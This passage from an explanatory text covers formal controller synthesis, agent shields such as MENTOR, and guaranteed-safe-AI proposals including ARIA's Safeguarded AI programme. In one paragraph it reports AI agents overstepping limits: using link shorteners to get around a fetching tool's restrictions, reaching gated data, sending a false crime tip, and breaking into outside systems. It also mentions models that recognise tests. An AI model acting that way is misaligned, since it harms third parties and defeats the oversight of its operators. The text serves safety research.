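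The choice of translator greatly affects the success rate. In the Operations tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had translated the manual, and on 34% when a Claude Sonnet model had.

Errors by the labeller can be even more damaging. In MANTRA's "Sneaky Sasquatch" tasks, Qwen3's score on the same three-run measure was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but 2% to 7% with open models not specially trained for labelling. Without a shield, Qwen3 scored 33% even on the stricter five-run measure, so a shield with bad labels was much worse than none. With a small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels as the labeller, the score was 68%.

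MENTOR also doesn't enforce obligations indefinitely. In the MANTRA tests, agents could make up to 40 calls, but after 25 the shield let them end the task even if a booking was still due. This prevents endless runs when the agent is stuck, but it gives up the progress guarantee.

MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can stop an agent from booking a forbidden flight but not from telling a traveller that a rejected booking went through. Anand and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require conversation with people, such as most customer service.

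## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Every synthesized controller has a limit like MENTOR's, whose game leaves out conversation. The algorithm proves that every trace satisfies the specification, but a trace is only a list of values that the controller reads and writes. For a real robot or a real office, the guarantee is a conditional:

The system does what the designer wanted if the abstraction includes every relevant event, the sensors report those events correctly, the assumptions hold, the formula expresses what the designer meant, and the controller runs as designed.

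The synthesis algorithm checks none of these five conditions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

| Condition | How it could fail for the courier |
|---|---|
| The abstraction includes every relevant event | A cleaner picks the robot up and puts it down at the far end of the corridor |
| The sensors report events correctly | The door is made of glass, so the laser scanner reports it open when it is shut |
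| The assumptions hold | The tenants next door move out and lock the door for good |
| The formula expresses what the designer meant | The robot should stay put after an alarm until the all-clear, but stays put only while the siren sounds |
| The controller runs as designed | The robot's computer is overloaded, so the robot acts on an old door reading and hits a door that has just shut |

In the formula G(go → open), *open* stands for the sensor's reading. If the sensor reads a closed glass door as open, the robot can drive into it and the log will still satisfy the formula at every step. For a language-model agent, the sensor is whatever turns text into events, such as MENTOR's labeller.

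Engineers can include some of these failures in the game. They can model a faulty sensor by giving the environment an extra move, and a one-step delay by making the controller move first. These changes make the game harder for the controller to win, and the guarantee then also depends on errors and delays staying within the limits the engineers chose.

### An opponent with a fixed set of moves

A worst-case guarantee covers every sequence of moves the adversary can make in the model, but nothing outside the model. In the battery game, it covers the case where every step uses two units forever, which is unlikely in a real corridor. It doesn't cover a cleaner moving the robot more than one place in a few seconds, because the adversary can shift the robot by at most one place per step.

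Suppose the courier is at distance 1 with 6 units of charge when a cleaner moves it to distance 4. The four steps home may use 8 units, so the courier may be stranded. Assuming that the moves already in the model could use more charge doesn't prevent this. If the designer allows for steps that use 3 units, the safe range shrinks from 2 to 1, but the courier can still be at distance 1 with 6 units when the cleaner arrives.

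Suppose the designer adds the missing move, so that someone may carry the robot to any place in the corridor once per trip. The robot must then always be able to get home from distance 4. That takes 8 units, which it has only on the dock, so its safe range is 0. If people may carry it as often as they like, the task is unrealizable. The designer then needs an assumption, for example that anyone who lifts the robot puts it back on its dock, and the cleaners have to be told to do this.

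Agents that act through software can, on their own, act outside the modelled environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia.

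Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but four earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when in fact a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude then broke into other organizations' real systems. These agents didn't have synthesized controllers, but a controller would have had the same problem, because a proof that no action in the simulation can harm outsiders doesn't hold if the simulation is connected to the internet.

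### Specifications that are realizable and wrong

A wrong formula can be hard to notice because the controller does exactly what the formula requires. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 university students through a 13-week course where the students wrote specifications in the Spectra language, synthesized controllers and ran them in simulations. The students were good programmers, and more than half already worked as software engineers. The teachers explained what Spectra's constructs mean but deliberately didn't teach temporal logic or how the synthesizer works.

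After a four-week introduction, the students worked in pairs on four tasks: a robot that avoids obstacles, a patrolling robot, a robot vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. They saved 599 versions of 88 specifications and exchanged 2,809 messages with the teachers and each other.

Of the specifications the participants saved, 12% were unrealizable, a problem the tool at least reports. But all the participants also found bugs in realizable specifications that they had believed were correct. These specifications were even *well-separated*, meaning the controller can't win by forcing an assumption to fail.

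One team found that it had mistakenly written some guarantees as assumptions. The specification was still realizable and well-separated, so checking for those properties did not reveal the mistake. Another team assumed that a robot's engine problem ends in the same step that the robot reaches its starting square. Because the environment moves first, it would have had to respond to a move the robot had not yet made. The team noticed the error only when it reread its simulation code, and fixed it by letting the problem end one step later.

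The students also used the tool's output to choose assumptions. When the junction specification was unrealizable, one team learned from an unrealizable core that permanent fog would hold up the cars, so the team assumed that the fog keeps clearing. The next core pointed to permanent roadworks, so the team assumed that these keep ending too. The specification was still unrealizable, because roadworks could follow the fog. Like the algorithms that compute assumptions, the team was looking for whatever would make the game winnable.

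Most teams found their bugs by running the controller against a simulated environment that behaved at random. This works poorly for rare events. One team saw certain problems only once in many runs and carried on, believing that everything worked. Others wrote scripts for particular edge cases or made rare events more frequent. Synthesis ensured that the controller met the specification, but the students still had to test whether the specification was right.

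The tools for analysing specifications became less useful as the specifications grew. One counterstrategy had more than 200 states, and the students gave up trying to follow it. Another team got an unrealizable core of 14 guarantees and had to wait at least half an hour for each check, so it went back to commenting out rules by hand.

Ma'ayan and Maoz didn't count how many specifications were wrong, so the study gives no error rate. The students all came from one university and used one tool. Experts in temporal logic would probably make fewer mistakes, but they also write larger specifications.

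### From English to formulas

Several teams had trouble with timing. One asked whether "P becomes true after Q" means that P stays true for one step or forever, and whether it starts in the current step or the next. The English wording is ambiguous, so whoever writes the formula has to choose a meaning. The courier's instructions contain some examples of this ambiguity.

| Instruction | Tempting formula | What goes wrong | Better formula |
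|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm, stay put until the all-clear | G(alarm → ¬go) | The robot may drive as soon as the siren pauses | G(alarm → (¬go W clear)) |
| Always drive when the door is open | open → go | The rule applies only to the first step | G(open → go) |
| Don't drive before the door first opens | ¬go U open | The robot must make sure that the door opens | ¬go W open |
| When a parcel arrives in room A, take it to room B | G(parcel → F b) | A robot already in room B has nothing left to do | G(parcel → F(a ∧ F b)) |

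A synthesis tool catches only the third mistake, because the robot can't open the door, which makes the specification unrealizable. The other three formulas require too little of the robot, so the tool accepts them and returns a controller.

Language models can do the translation, as they do in MENTOR, but high accuracy on single sentences isn't enough for a long specification. The junction specifications had a median of 17 assumptions and 30 guarantees. If a translator gets each of 47 rules right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of them right only 9% of the time, or 62% of the time if its accuracy per rule is 99%. To get the whole specification right 95% of the time, it needs an accuracy of about 99.9% per rule.

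Accuracy is also hard to measure when the English is ambiguous. A test that compares each translation with one reference formula may reject a sensible reading, and a match doesn't prove that a particular designer meant that reading.

The designer can settle the question by looking at a trace on which two readings differ. In one such trace for the alarm rule, the siren sounds in step 1 and stops in step 2, and the robot drives in step 2 although no all-clear has come. The first formula in the table allows this, but the better one forbids it. A program can find such traces by searching for one that satisfies one formula and violates the other. The designer can then decide, without reading any temporal logic, whether the robot's behaviour is acceptable. This method only compares proposed formulas, so it misses a rule that nobody thought of.

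### Guarantees for AI systems in general

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to come with similar proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an approach with three components, each of which has a counterpart in reactive synthesis.

| Guaranteed safe AI | Reactive synthesis |
|---|---|
| A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world | The abstraction and the assumptions |
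| A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable | The guarantees |
| A verifier supplies a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model | The game solver, or a model checker if the controller comes from elsewhere |

The proposal is broader than reactive synthesis. The world model can include probabilities or several competing models. The result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never occurs. The AI system may also be a trained neural network that the verifier only checks.

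Omitted events are as much of a problem here, so the definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should allow too much rather than too little. A model is called sound if it allows everything the real world can do, and possibly more. A system that is safe in a sound model is also safe in reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence in the most capable systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently outside it. Statistical estimates also depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on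 similar roads among similar drivers. People may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

The last example counts against proofs too. A synthesized driving controller would depend on an assumption about other drivers, and that assumption could fail for the same reason. The advantage of a proof is that the assumption is written down, so someone can keep checking whether it holds.

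Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could use that theory because they can measure the strength of steel and the weight of a train. People who disagree about guaranteed safe AI largely disagree about whether anyone can measure the things a general-purpose agent deals with in the same way.

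### Can a model include people?

Critics think people are the hardest part of the environment to model. An agent that talks to people affects them through what it writes, so a sound model would have to include every way they might react. Nobody knows how to write such a model and still prove anything useful with it. The specification is also a problem, because "don't manipulate anyone" has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalize in general, but point to theoretical proposals for both.

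A designer can always make a model sound by giving the environment more freedom, but an environment with enough freedom defeats every controller. For example, if the model covers the cleaner by letting people carry the courier robot anywhere, the robot never leaves its dock.

The critics also complain that supporters use different kinds of systems to argue that the method is feasible and that it is necessary. Supporters cite aircraft and railways as evidence that it is feasible, but they argue that it is necessary by pointing to advanced general-purpose AI, for which nobody has demonstrated it.

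Defenders reply that a sound model doesn't have to be exact. It can leave a temperature unspecified, for instance, as long as the real temperature stays below the limit in the model. They would also have the specification list the states that the system must not enter in one particular setting, rather than try to capture human values as a whole. The verifier would only have to show, a step or two ahead, that a simple backup controller could still take over and bring the system to safety, instead of proving a powerful controller safe for all time.

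The courier could use this arrangement with a backup that drives straight home. The states from which the backup is sure to succeed are exactly the winning region. But the arrangement only works if the backup has a safe state to return to, such as a robot's dock. An agent that has emailed a customer's medical records to a stranger has no such state. For such agents, the verifier would have to check each message before it is sent, which again requires a model of the message's effects.

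Defenders also want a monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to the backup when the two don't match. The guarantee depends on the model, so checking whether the model still fits is useful, even though some critics say a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. A better objection is that the warning may come too late, as it might for the courier that the cleaner has carried to distance 4.

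Defenders of this approach point out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, and that theirs at least makes people write them down. They don't claim that it covers every risk from AI. They expect AI to help with the modelling, which until now has taken experts a lot of time. That would make models quicker to build, but it wouldn't settle whether a sound and useful model of human behaviour exists.

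The defenders' case is strongest for software, where the rules of the programming language and the processor are already written down. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that used formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system core. These components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The critics' case is strongest for open conversation, and most work by AI agents falls between the two.

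### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this line of research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and initially led, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an output through after verifying it.

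By late 2026 the programme had moved far from that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the phase that would have funded a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that phase went to software tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

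ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but allowed the first-round projects to run to their scheduled end. The programme's main applications are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

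A proof about a gatekeeper does not protect anyone from a model that people can run without one. According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the original plan also depended on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false.

The programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware already in use. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Older theoretical work continues alongside them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on proof certificates for temporal logic and a completed one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian approach came up earlier. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

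Cybersecurity suits the method because much of the dispute about modelling people doesn't arise there. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory holds no matter what inputs an attacker chooses. It doesn't hold if the processor has a flaw that the model leaves out, or if the attacker talks an employee into handing over a password.

Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more and longer proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and check. The programme therefore includes work on ways to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also includes research on how the people affected by a specification should decide which risks are acceptable, a question the students did not have to answer for their simulated junction.
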